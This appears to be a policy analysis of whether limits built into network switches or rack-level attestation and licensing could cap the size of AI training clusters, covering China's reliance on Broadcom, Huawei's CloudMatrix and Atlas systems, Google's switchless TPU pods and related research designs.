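NVIDIA has also started to license NVLink through a programme called NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies build processors that connect to an NVLink network. Only NVIDIA makes the switches for these networks, so licensing may extend its influence, because more chips will depend on its switches.

Open standards have so far increased the number of switch brands more than the number of chip designers. HPE developed its UALink switch with Broadcom, and Arista is one of Broadcom's main customers. A US rule covering all American chip designers would still reach most of this equipment. The greater long-term risk to such a rule is that Chinese companies can use the same published standards to build switches that work with a wide range of other equipment.

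### How dependent is China?

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that SASAC, the Chinese agency in charge of state-owned companies, had spent several weeks surveying the use of Broadcom switches in state-controlled data centers. Broadcom's products could account for as much as 90% of the switches there, according to *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports* (Reuters, 2026), though Reuters could not verify the story. SASAC may now issue informal guidance telling these data centers to use fewer Broadcom switches. China has already barred NVIDIA's products from the same facilities.

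The 90% is an upper figure from a preliminary survey and covers only state-controlled data centers, not those of private companies such as DeepSeek. It is also unclear what SASAC counted. Broadcom mainly sells chips, so many of the "Broadcom switches" are probably switches that other companies, including Chinese ones, built with Broadcom chips. If so, a switch's Chinese brand is weak evidence that its supply is independent of the US.

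Even a much lower figure would show that Broadcom is still important in a part of the economy where China's government has pushed hard for domestic technology. Most state-controlled data centers apparently still depend on Broadcom, even though they have managed without NVIDIA. If the US had several years ago required Broadcom to build port licences into its chips, those licences would now cover much of China's state-owned computing.

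Sales data up to early 2026 show little sign that Chinese switches were quickly replacing imports. Huawei is the largest Chinese vendor in IDC's figures, and its Ethernet switch revenue can be compared with the growth of the whole Asia-Pacific market:

| Growth over a year earlier | Huawei | Asia-Pacific market |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (IDC) | −2.0% | 24.0% |
| Q3 2025 (Butler and Jirovsky) | 15.2% | 32.7% |
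| Q1 2026 (IDC) | 27.2% | 25.9% |

Huawei grew more slowly than the region in 2025 and about as fast in early 2026. The comparison is rough because Huawei's figures include office switches and sales outside Asia. Another Chinese company could also have gained market share, and the data predate SASAC's survey.

Apart from Huawei, the best-known Chinese designer of switch chips is Centec, based in Suzhou. LP Information's *Global Data Center Ethernet Switch Chips Market Growth 2026-2032* lists it among the main suppliers, alongside Broadcom, Marvell and NVIDIA, but gives no market share. Centec planned to introduce a 25.6 Tb/s chip in 2024, about five years after Broadcom's Tomahawk 4 reached that capacity. Centec may have progressed further since then. Even at the same headline capacity, one chip can handle congestion worse than another or use more power. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, also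 designs networking chips.

A five-year lag would matter less for switches than for AI chips. Chips at the Tomahawk 4's level can connect the cluster of 8,192 GPUs with four times as many switches. TSMC made the Tomahawk 4 on a 7-nanometre process, and China's largest foundry, SMIC, already makes chips in that class, so China could probably make such switch chips without TSMC. The main obstacle may be factory capacity, since Huawei's AI chips need the same production lines.

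Chinese suppliers may also soon get much larger orders. Beijing is preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan (about $295 billion) on data centers over five years, partly to reduce its reliance on US chip suppliers, according to *China's CNY2tn data center plan puts domestic AI chips at the core* (Gao, 2026). If SASAC's guidance applies to those data centers, Centec and its competitors would have a large protected market where they could improve their products.

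A US limit enforced through switch makers would give China another reason to buy from its own suppliers, and public debate about the limit might be enough to prompt stockpiling. The limit would probably work best in its first few years, while Chinese chips are still scarce. It would mostly affect new clusters, because the Broadcom switches already in Chinese data centers would keep working without a licence.

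## What does Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 show about switch supply?

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 AI chips so closely that they work almost as one machine. Its fastest network uses Huawei's own link technology instead of NVIDIA's or Broadcom's. The system is strong evidence that China can build a large scale-up network without Western switch brands, but many of its other parts came from abroad, and the origin of its switch chips is unclear.

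### How Huawei joins 384 chips

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Huawei, describe the hardware in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The AI chip is the Ascend 910C, which combines two identical dies in one package. Each server has eight of these chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. The whole system, which Huawei calls a supernode, has 48 servers in 12 racks, plus four racks that contain only switches.

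The scale-up network is called UnifiedBus, or UB. Each 910C can send 392 GB/s through it, or about 3.1 Tb/s. The network has two layers of switches:

- Inside each server, the seven switch chips each have 16 links to the second layer, and each link carries 28 GB/s.
- The four switch racks hold 112 more switch chips with 48 ports each, one for every server.

The links leaving a server can carry 7 × 16 × 28 = 3,136 GB/s, as much as its eight AI chips can send (8 × 392). A die can therefore read from another server's memory at 164 GB/s, almost as fast as the 167 GB/s it gets within its own server. Small messages take 1.9 microseconds between servers, compared with 1.2 within one. Each switch has 48 ports, so the design can connect at most 48 servers.

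The whole network contains 448 switch chips, more than the number of AI chips it connects.

Two slower networks lead out of the supernode. The first, a scale-out Ethernet network, gives each AI chip 400 Gb/s to reach other supernodes. The second gives each server 400 Gb/s for storage, management and users, through a DPU that Huawei calls Qingtian.

Copper cables work over only about a metre at these speeds, so a network that spans 16 racks needs optical fibre. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the system uses 6,912 optical modules of 400 Gb/s each. Huawei's published design supports a figure of this size. It has 48 × 112 = 5,376 links between the two layers of switches. If each module carries two links and every link needs a module at both ends, the scale-up network alone uses 5,376 modules, or 14 per AI chip.

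### Comparison with NVIDIA's rack

NVIDIA's equivalent at the time was the GB200 NVL72. Huawei has published the speed of its chips and links, but the power figures are outside estimates. heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* puts the CloudMatrix at about 560 kW, and Patel and colleagues estimate that it uses 4.1 times as much power as NVIDIA's rack. NVIDIA's computing speed below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and its link speed comes from *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*.

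| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Source of the CloudMatrix figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the scale-up network | 384 | 72 | Huawei |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 0.75 PFLOP/s | 2.5 PFLOP/s | Huawei |
| 16-bit speed in total | 289 PFLOP/s | 180 PFLOP/s | Calculated from Huawei's figures |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip, one direction | 392 GB/s | 900 GB/s | Huawei |
| Fast memory in total | 49 TB | 13.5 TB | Calculated from Huawei's figures |
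| Power | about 560 kW | about 137 kW | Outside estimates |

Each Ascend chip has 30% of the computing speed of NVIDIA's and 44% of the link bandwidth. Huawei makes up for this by connecting over five times as many chips, so its whole system has 1.6 times the computing speed of NVIDIA's. Patel and colleagues round Huawei's total up to 300 PFLOP/s and call it almost double NVIDIA's, which somewhat overstates the difference. The CloudMatrix also uses about 2.5 times as much energy per calculation as NVIDIA's system.

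NVIDIA announced a similar optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the optical modules and the second layer of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei has more reason to accept these drawbacks because it cannot buy better chips. Patel and colleagues argue that China has plenty of electricity and is mainly short of chips.

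The trade does not completely avoid that shortage, since the 448 switch chips may need the same production lines as the AI processors.

### Evidence from inference and training

Zuo and colleagues tested the system by serving DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips, using 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. The 160 chips spread each layer's experts over 320 dies, one expert per die, so the all-to-all traffic between experts ran across more than twice as many chips as NVIDIA's rack contains.

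Each 910C processed 5,655 prompt tokens per second or generated 1,943 tokens per second. Both figures are about 90% of published results for an H100, although the 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. The paper's headline figure of 6,688 prompt tokens per second is a projection that assumes work is perfectly balanced among the experts. The generation speed also assumes that the system correctly predicts an extra token 70% of the time.

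The network probably explains part of this efficiency. With experts spread over 256 dies, collecting their results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360 for 256 H800s. But the H800s communicated through ordinary network cards, so a test against NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack would be more informative.

There is much less evidence of large training runs. 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, reports that Huawei describes the CloudMatrix as the only Chinese supernode to have trained a state-of-the-art model. In September 2026, Huawei added that developers had trained more than 40 models on Ascend chips, according to 黄 (2026), in *首个采用NPO的昇腾960超节点来了！华为新款AI芯片将提前推出*. Neither claim shows how many supernodes worked together on one model, the number that matters most for a cluster-size limit.

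Huawei's forecasts for larger clusters also disagree. At the same event, it said that UnifiedBus raises the share of peak speed that a 100,000-chip cluster can use from 20% to 35%, a factor of 1.75. A Huawei simulation reported by 黄 gives a factor of 2.75 for supernodes of 4,096 chips compared with ordinary eight-chip servers. The smaller gain is easier to believe, because Huawei says communication takes over 40% of training time in a conventional cluster. If the gain came only from eliminating that time, communication would have to take 43% of training time for a factor of 1.75 and 64% for a factor of 2.75.

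### Where the parts come from

Huawei designed the 910C, but TSMC made most of the dies. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei got around US sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. The US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others obtained samples of the 910C and its predecessor, and every one contained TSMC dies. SMIC can also make the chip, using equipment from the US, the Netherlands and Japan.

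The memory came mainly from Samsung. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. They say more was still reaching China inside cheap packages that buyers could remove it from. Samsung told Wccftech that it strictly follows US export rules, but Huawei could still have bought the memory before the ban or through other companies.

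The switch chips are harder to trace because Huawei has not said which factory makes them. In September 2026, Huawei presented 11 chips it had developed for its supernodes and clusters, including switch chips for both scale-up and scale-out networks (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). The CloudMatrix's switch chips are probably an earlier generation of the same family.

SMIC could probably produce the switch chips, since each second-layer chip carries only 48 × 28 GB/s, or about 10.8 Tb/s, less than half the capacity of Broadcom's Tomahawk 4. But Huawei may have obtained them from TSMC, as it did its processors. It is also unclear who made the optical modules, although Patel and colleagues count networking equipment among China's manufacturing strengths.

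The CloudMatrix therefore shows that Huawei can design a competitive network. It does not show that China can manufacture the whole system alone.

### What Huawei has announced and what it has delivered

Huawei counted just over 300 deployed CloudMatrix-type supernodes at more than 20 customers in September 2025 (CGTN, 2025), and over 750 by July 2026. *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相* (王, 2026) reports that the count had passed 1,000, at more than 370 customers, by September 2026. If all of them are full-sized, they contain at least 384,000 chips. The average customer has about three supernodes, so the total is weak evidence of how large the largest cluster is.

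Even this growth is weak evidence of independent manufacturing. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC supplied enough dies for 1.05 million 910Cs, in addition to the dies for the previous model. That many 910Cs would fill about 2,700 supernodes, so every supernode deployed so far could contain TSMC dies.

The newer systems are a better test. When Huawei announced them in 2025, it said it would rely on manufacturing processes practically available in mainland China. It has since reduced their size:

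| System | Chips, as announced in 2025 | Maximum given in September 2026 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 1,024 | In commercial use, number not published |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 | 4,096 | Due in the second and third quarters of 2027 |

In early 2026, Huawei was still advertising the Atlas 950 with up to 8,192 chips (AAP's *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing*). The machine it exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, and 陶 describes it as expandable to 8,192. But by September, 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, gave 1,024 as the maximum for that generation. The reports do not explain the change. A supernode of 1,024 chips is still much larger than NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack.

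The Atlas 960 would move the optical parts to within a few centimetres of the AI chips. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that 5,500 of these optical units replace 40,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kW, about as much power as an entire CloudMatrix uses. Huawei says the units are in mass production and use its own technology, but the supernode is not yet on sale.

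Huawei is also trying to turn UnifiedBus into a shared standard. It published the specification for version 2.0 in 2025, and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes it as designed for more than 10,000 chips in one supernode and a million in a cluster. In principle, other Chinese companies could now make compatible chips and switches, which would reduce their dependence on Huawei and Broadcom, but an open specification does not give them more factory capacity. It is unclear whether any of them sells a UnifiedBus switch yet. *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套* (李, 2026) reports that Baidu, Alibaba and ZTE showed their own supernodes in July 2026, so Huawei is not the only Chinese company working on large scale-up networks.

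### What a limit in Western switches could reach

A limit built into NVIDIA or Broadcom switches would not affect the UnifiedBus network inside a CloudMatrix. It might affect the Ethernet network between CloudMatrix systems, because that network can use ordinary switches and many Chinese state data centers apparently rely on Broadcom's. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 260 CloudMatrix systems, so a limit on the links between them could still matter.

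That opportunity is shrinking because Huawei's newer design also uses UnifiedBus between supernodes, with Huawei's own scale-out switches. 李 (2026) reports that two layers of these switches can connect about 32,000 Ascend 960 chips in one network, or 512,000 using several networks in parallel. Those sizes fit the formula for a two-tier tree, k²/2, where k is the number of ports per switch, with 256 ports in the first case and 1,024 slower ports in the second. If Huawei delivers these switches in quantity, its customers will not need Western ones at any level of the cluster.

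Large supernodes also weaken a bandwidth cap between them. At the 8 bytes per parameter that Lucid assumes for training, the CloudMatrix's 49 TB of memory can just hold a 6-trillion-parameter model, Lucid's estimate for a current frontier model. The Atlas 960 is supposed to have about 1 PB, enough for the 60-trillion-parameter model that Lucid's cap is meant to stop. An operator could then train a complete copy of the model in each supernode, so the cap would have to be much lower to have the same effect.

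Western switch makers would have more influence outside China for now, because Huawei has few chips to spare. Huawei has shelved its global chip rollout because demand in China exceeds supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). However, it planned to offer Ascend 950 clusters to foreign customers through its cloud from 30 November (TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026)). A foreign developer could use such a service without importing Huawei hardware.

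The US and its allies still have some influence over the supply of memory and chip-making equipment. Restricting these supplies can reduce the number of Ascend chips Huawei makes, but cannot control how its customers connect them. Huawei could control these connections itself, because its MatrixLink software already manages routing and link settings on both the UnifiedBus and Ethernet networks, through a program on the Qingtian card in each server. A cluster-size limit could use the same software, but it would need Huawei's cooperation and probably the Chinese government's.

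## Can large clusters be built without packet switches?

A cluster can be built without packet switches, although NVIDIA's, AMD's and Huawei's current systems use them to connect chips. In a direct network, each chip is linked to a few neighbours and forwards data meant for chips further away. In a circuit-switched network, optical circuit switches connect one fibre to another, often with tiny mirrors, and hold the connection until the operator changes it. These switches do not read the data, so they cannot sort packets from one fibre to different destinations. Google combines the two methods and has connected thousands of chips this way since 2020.

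The simplest direct network is a ring, which needs two links per chip. A mesh is a grid of linked chips. Linking the chips on opposite edges of the grid as well turns every row into a ring and the grid into a torus.

### A torus of 4,096 chips

In a 16 × 16 × 16 torus of 4,096 chips, each chip has six links, two for each dimension. Every row is a ring of 16, so two chips are at most eight hops apart along any dimension and at most 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 hops apart in total. In a three-tier tree of packet switches, data crosses at most five switches.

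The number of links between two halves of the torus, each with 2,048 chips, limits how much data can move across the whole network. A cut between the halves passes through 16 × 16 = 256 rings. It breaks each ring twice, once in the middle and once at the wraparound link that closes the ring, so 512 links connect the halves.

This bottleneck hardly affects ring-style exchanges. When chips average gradients around a ring, each one sends only to its neighbour, so every link can run at full speed at once. Each chip sends about twice the gradient's size in data, however many chips are in the ring. Pipeline traffic also goes only to neighbours.

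The all-to-all traffic of a mixture-of-experts model fares much worse. Suppose each chip sends data at rate r, spread evenly over all the others, and each link can carry B in each direction. Half of every chip's traffic has to reach the other half of the torus:

2,048 × r/2 ≤ 512 × B, so r ≤ B/2.

In a three-dimensional torus, each chip has six links, so if each link carries bandwidth B, a chip can send 6B to its neighbours. In an all-to-all exchange, each chip can send at most r = 8B/k, where k is the number of chips along each side of the torus. When k is 16, this limit is B/2, a twelfth of what the chip can send to its neighbours. A torus with eight times as many chips has twice as many along each side, which halves the rate for each chip.

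Developers can reduce the problem by keeping a layer's experts on nearby chips. Within a 4 × 4 × 4 block of the larger torus, each chip can send at rate B, twice as fast as across the whole torus. Such a block has 64 chips, and DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer of V3 over the same number.

### Google's TPU pods

Google calls its AI chips tensor processing units (TPUs) and calls a group of them that shares one direct network a pod. Second-generation pods connected up to 256 chips in a two-dimensional torus, and third-generation pods connected up to 1,024. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth generation, which can form the torus in the example above.

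Each rack holds a 4 × 4 × 4 block of 64 chips, linked by electrical cables. Sixteen optical links leave each of the block's six faces, 96 in all. Each link is paired with one from the opposite face, and both go to the same optical circuit switch, which can close the rings. A pod therefore needs 48 switches, each with 128 working ports, two for each of the 64 racks.

The mirrors can move in milliseconds, but Google keeps them in one arrangement for a whole training job. Their main benefit is that an operator can combine any free blocks and leave out broken ones. Leaving out broken blocks matters because a full pod has 1,024 host computers, and if each is available 99.9% of the time, all of them are working at once only 36% of the time.

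The optical parts make up less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power use. Jouppi and colleagues report that large language models train at about 60% of the chips' peak speed on average. They also simulated a version in which 568 InfiniBand switches replaced the 48 optical ones. Averaging gradients took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, and all-to-all exchanges 1.2 to 2.4 times. They thought whole training runs might slow by only about 10%, however. The comparison favours the torus, since the InfiniBand links had half the speed of the TPU links. Even so, Google does not seem to have lost much performance by leaving out packet switches.

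Optical switches can also ease the all-to-all problem by connecting blocks in a "twisted" torus, where some of the links between blocks lead to different rows. This shortens the longest paths. The twist raised measured all-to-all throughput by 63% on 128 chips and 31% on 256.

Pods have since more than doubled in size, with the TPU v5p reaching 8,960 chips. A pod of the current training chip, the TPU 8t, connects 9,600 chips in a three-dimensional torus, according to Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026). ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the pod's peak speed as 121 exaflops (121 billion billion operations per second) at 4-bit precision. Even at a tenth of that speed, one pod would need less than ten days to finish the run of 10²⁵ operations that Rahman modelled.

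Faster links make up for some of the torus's weakness. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* gives the new chips' link bandwidth as 19.2 Tb/s per chip, double the previous generation's. If that figure counts both directions, a chip in a 16 × 16 × 16 torus could still send 0.8 Tb/s in an all-to-all exchange, as much as a fast network card.

Google's TPU 8i, designed for inference, replaces the torus with a layout called Boardfly, which also works without packet switches. Four chips form a board, eight fully connected boards form a group, and optical circuit switches link 36 groups into a pod of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. Data needs at most seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus of 1,024 chips. Gupta and Mugazambi say the shorter paths speed up all-to-all traffic.

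Google does use packet switches between its training pods. Its Virgo network has two layers of these switches and can connect over 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods.

Direct cables could probably replace Virgo in a training run where pods exchange only gradients. A model with a trillion parameters has a gradient of 2 TB, and in a ring of 14 pods each pod would send about 3.7 TB per step. If a step takes five seconds, each pod sends 0.74 TB/s, which eight cables of 800 Gb/s can carry. Google would lose the freedom to divide its chips among many jobs, but an operator trying to avoid a rule on packet switches might accept that loss.

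### Amazon adds switches

Amazon started with a similar design. Its Trainium2 chips link directly to one another in a two-dimensional torus of 16 chips or a three-dimensional torus of 64, as SemiAnalysis explains. In Trainium3, Amazon replaced the torus with its own packet switch, the NeuronSwitch, which joins 64 or 144 chips. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* gives mixture-of-experts models and inference as the main reasons. The switch builds on technology from Astera Labs, according to Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025), so a rule aimed at the best-known switch makers could fail to cover it.

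The next generation will be much larger. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that up to 1,152 Trainium4 chips will share one scale-up network, and Amazon expects the first systems in the second half of 2027.

Amazon has so far rented out Trainium through its own cloud, which gives a regulator one operator to deal with. But it plans to start selling Trainium3 to others in 2027, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026).

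Some other chips also link directly, but in small groups. AMD's MI300X servers connect each of eight chips to the other seven. Intel's Gaudi 3 has 24 Ethernet ports of 200 Gb/s on the chip. In a standard eight-chip server, each chip uses 21 ports to connect to the other chips and three to connect outside the server, where they can link to any Ethernet switch or directly to another chip.

### Designs with fewer packet switches

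Several research groups have tried to reduce the number of packet switches in order to save money.

Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023), in *Rail-only*, found that more than 99% of GPU pairs exchanged no data during training of the language models they studied. Large clusters often have "rails", in which the first GPU of every server connects to one set of switches, the second GPU to another set, and so on. A further layer of switches joins the rails. Wang and colleagues therefore remove that layer. Data bound for another rail first crosses the fast links inside a server.

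They calculate that this cuts the network's cost by 38% to 77%. All-to-all exchanges take 8.2% longer on A100 servers and 11.2% longer on H100 servers. These figures come from a mathematical model, but DeepSeek trained V3 on parallel networks with a similar layout.

Rail-only clusters still need packet switches, though possibly far fewer. With 128-port switches, Wang and colleagues count 256 switches for 32,768 GPUs instead of 1,280. That reduction depends on scale-up groups of 256 GPUs, and the count excludes the switches inside those groups. With ordinary eight-GPU servers, each rail would contain 4,096 GPUs and need 96 switches, for a total of 768. A regulator's estimate of cluster size based on switch orders could therefore be too low by a factor of about 1.7, or five with very large scale-up groups.

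Huawei's design, described by Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *UB-Mesh*, goes further by linking the 64 chips in a rack directly. Each chip connects to every other chip on its board and to one on each of the other boards, and it can forward data for its neighbours. Sixteen racks form a pod of 1,024 chips. In simulations checked against prototype hardware, training ran at 93% to 96% of the speed of a fully switched network. The design used 98% fewer large switches and delivered about twice as much performance for the money.

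UB-Mesh still uses switches, however. Every 64-chip rack contains 72 small switch chips, which connect the 64 chips to other racks and to the rack's ordinary processors, and large switches join the pods. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 relies on switches even more.

*InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also known as InfiniteHBD, puts the circuit switching into the optical transceivers at the ends of the cables. Each transceiver can send light down either of two fibres or loop it back into its own server. Servers can therefore form rings of any length and skip a broken neighbour in less than a millisecond. Shou and colleagues estimate that the network would cost 31% as much as the one in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack.

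They also report that it would let a very large cluster train Llama 3.1 405B up to 3.37 times as efficiently as ordinary eight-GPU servers. That gain is probably too high, because their simulator underestimates the ordinary servers. It predicts 26% of peak speed for 16,384 H100s in such servers, but Meta's real training run reached about 40%. The design handles only ring traffic, and other traffic goes over an ordinary network of packet switches.

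Only the design in *RailX* (2025) would connect more than 100,000 chips through a single layer of circuit switches. *RailX* estimates that connecting 200,000 chips would cost about $1.3 billion, or $6,500 per chip. It also estimates that the design would cost less than half as much as a tree of packet switches for the same all-to-all bandwidth.

| System | Status | Chips linked without packet switches | Where packet switches remain |
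|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | In use since 2020 | 4,096 | Between pods |
| TPU 8t | Current training chip | 9,600 | Between pods |
| Trainium2 | In use | 64 | Between groups |
| Trainium3 | In use | None | Throughout |
| Rail-only | Mathematical model | None beyond the server | Within each rail |
| UB-Mesh | Prototype parts and simulation | 64 | Between racks and pods |
| InfinitePOD | 32-GPU ring and simulation | Rings of any size | Traffic outside the rings |
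| RailX | Published design | Over 100,000 | None between chips |

Clusters of about 10,000 chips therefore work without packet switches today. For 100,000 chips the evidence is still on paper.

### Could an operator rewire chips made for switches?

If packet switches became hard to buy, an operator might try to connect existing NVIDIA servers directly.

Rewiring NVLink to connect GPUs without switches would be difficult, although the GPUs have enough links. An A100 has 12, or two for each of six neighbours, and NVIDIA connected some older GPUs directly. The first problem is that a GPU made for a switched network relies on the switch to forward data, whereas every TPU since 2017 has contained its own router, as Jouppi and colleagues note. Without a switch, software would have to receive the data into the GPU's memory and send it out again. That would matter little in a ring exchange, where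 each chip has to add its own values anyway, but it would slow all-to-all traffic badly.

Firmware is probably the bigger problem. NVIDIA's software sets up NVLink through the switches, so an operator who wanted a different layout would need new circuit boards or cabling, and either NVIDIA's help or a way to bypass its firmware signature checks.

The scale-out network is much easier to rewire. Its network cards use standard protocols, and two cards can communicate over a single cable. A standard H100 server has eight 400 Gb/s cards, each as fast as a TPU v4 link. An operator could build a torus of servers by connecting six of each server's cards to neighbouring servers, leaving NVLink unchanged inside each one.

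Llama 3.1 405B gives an idea of how well this could work. Suppose 2,048 servers, or 16,384 GPUs, are connected in a 16 × 16 × 8 torus. Each copy of the model forms a pipeline of 16 servers along one dimension, and the other two dimensions hold 128 copies. Each server has a sixteenth of the gradient, about 51 GB, and sends roughly 100 GB per step to average it. At 50 GB/s this takes two seconds, or one if the data travels both ways around the ring. Meta's training steps took about 6.2 seconds, so training would be at most a third slower, and less if the servers keep computing during the exchange.

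Mixture-of-experts models would need a different layout. In a group of eight servers, each server could use seven cards to connect directly to the other seven servers, which gives 64 GPUs for the experts. The eighth card in each server could connect to other groups.

Going without packet switches would hurt reliability more than speed. With packet switches, a spare server anywhere in the cluster can take over from a broken one. In a fixed torus, someone has to replace the broken server in place or move its cables, and meanwhile the failure can slow the healthy servers around it. The operator would also have to write software to route data through the servers.

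Nobody appears to have published a test of a large cluster built without packet switches. Shou and colleagues built a ring of 32 GPUs without switches. It used 77% of its links' bandwidth, close to the 82% that an ordinary H100 server uses. But those GPUs had links designed to run between servers.

### Rules on optical switches and link ports

A rule on packet switches would not affect a 9,600-chip TPU pod unless it defined "switch" broadly enough to include the router inside every TPU. The rule would make NVIDIA clusters less convenient and less reliable, but determined operators could probably still build them.

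A rule on optical circuit switches would directly affect Google's pods. TPU v4 needs about one of these switches for every 85 chips. A verifier who controlled the switch settings could limit an operator to slices of a fixed size, in multiples of 64 chips. Jouppi and colleagues describe the separation between slices as an air gap, because no light passes from one to another. But the switches could not cap bandwidth, because they pass on whatever enters the fibre at full speed.

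An operator could also replace the optical switches with fixed cables. A pod of 4,096 chips would need 3,072 cables, which is manageable, but it could no longer work around failures. For now, the rule would also mostly affect Google. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes the company's use of optical circuit switches to connect over 1,000 chips as probably unique.

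Limits on a chip's link ports would apply with or without switches. But capping the number of ports, like capping the number of peers, would not restrict the size of a cluster, since six ports per chip are enough for a three-dimensional torus of any size. Banning optical ports would not restrict cluster size either. Liao and colleagues expect electrical cables to reach only about 10 metres, but a mesh can keep growing if each rack connects to the next.

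The rule would therefore have to cap the speed of the ports that lead out of a pod, or make chips check what they are connected to. In a TPU v4 system, the obvious boundary is the 64-chip rack. Its 96 optical links can together carry 38.4 Tb/s in each direction, and each link is 400 times faster than Lucid's 1 Gb/s cap. To comply, an operator would have to disconnect all 96 and serve users through the host computers' ordinary network, behind a limiter.

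## How do rack-scale systems and co-packaged optics change control?

NVIDIA and AMD now design their main AI systems as whole racks that include the chips, fast links and cooling. A regulator could therefore count, seal or license racks instead of individual chips. However, NVIDIA plans to run its fastest links across several racks. Co-packaged optics, which puts optical transmitters and receivers in the same package as a switch chip or processor, makes these longer links more practical.

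### What comes in a rack

In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, the ports for the network cards and DPUs are on the front of the 18 four-GPU compute trays. At the back, these trays and the nine NVLink switch trays plug into a spine of 5,000 copper cables, more than two miles in total, as Tom's Hardware reports. According to StorageReview, a compute tray slides onto self-aligning connectors. Technicians then only have to attach two coolant hoses and any network cables at the front.

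NVIDIA also supplies the firmware and the software that sets up the NVLink network, but other companies manufacture the racks. NVIDIA mentions Taiwan's largest server makers and more than 80 partners that support the rack design.

Customers can change some parts of a rack. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) expect large cloud companies to use their own front-end network cards instead of paying for NVIDIA's DPUs. NVIDIA also sells Rubin GPUs in groups of four for smaller servers, so a rule that covered only racks would miss those GPUs.

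### How a rack could prove what it contains

A chip with its own private key can already prove its identity and firmware. A rack could combine those proofs into one report:

1. A verifier sends the rack's controller a new random number.
2. The controller passes the number to every GPU, CPU, NVLink switch, network card and DPU. Each one signs a report that contains the number, its identity and a fingerprint of its firmware.
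3. The controller compares the reports with a parts list that the manufacturer signed when the rack left the factory.
4. It adds settings, such as which GPUs can reach each other over NVLink, then signs the whole bundle and returns it.

The verifier should check the components' signatures as well as the controller's. Otherwise, an operator who took over the controller could describe a rack that does not exist.

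NVIDIA has built many of the necessary parts to protect its customers' data. It announced rack-wide confidential computing for its Vera Rubin rack in January, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), and Tech Edition reports that the rack also offers hardware-based attestation. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Vera Rubin's revenue at $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, though this does not show how many buyers use the attestation features. AMD's July 2026 description of its Helios rack covers central management and partitioning, but not attestation.

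Combining the reports securely is still difficult. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, listed several open problems in a June talk. Manufacturers implement attestation differently, standards for judging the reports have gaps, and separate components need to be bound into one system to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

In a relay attack, a device that cannot pass a check forwards the check to one that can. Suppose an operator puts a GPU with modified firmware in the rack. When the check's random number arrives, the operator's software sends it to an unmodified GPU in another building and returns that GPU's answer. In a substitution attack, the operator replaces a component after it passes the check.

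Encrypted NVLink could help against both. If each GPU had to use its identity key to set up its encrypted links, the GPU that answered the check would also have to be the one that exchanges data in the rack. The NVLink switches could provide a second check because they connect to all 72 GPUs, so their list of connected GPUs should match the reports. These defenses are inferences from how the hardware works, and NVIDIA may solve the problem differently.

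Attestation also cannot detect an extra network card or hidden radio that does not sign anything, so Lucid Computing's design requires inspectors to look inside the machines at least once, particularly for wireless parts.

### A licence for a rack

A compute licence could build on this kind of report. This scheme is an inference from existing technology, not a product or a published proposal.

The regulator would sign a small file listing the rack's identity, its maximum speed for external communication and an expiry date. At start-up, the firmware in the GPUs and NVLink switches would compare this file with the rack's attestation report. If they matched, the rack would run normally, with external communication limited to the licensed speed. A company that only serves models could buy a rack licensed for standalone use, with NVLink at full speed but the scale-out network cards turned off.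 A frontier developer could buy the same rack with a licence that turns those cards on.

The GPUs and switches should enforce the licence because NVIDIA signs their firmware, whereas the operator administers the controller. If a licence expired, the firmware could turn off the connections to other racks and leave those within the rack working, much like the small-cluster fallback Petrie and colleagues suggest.

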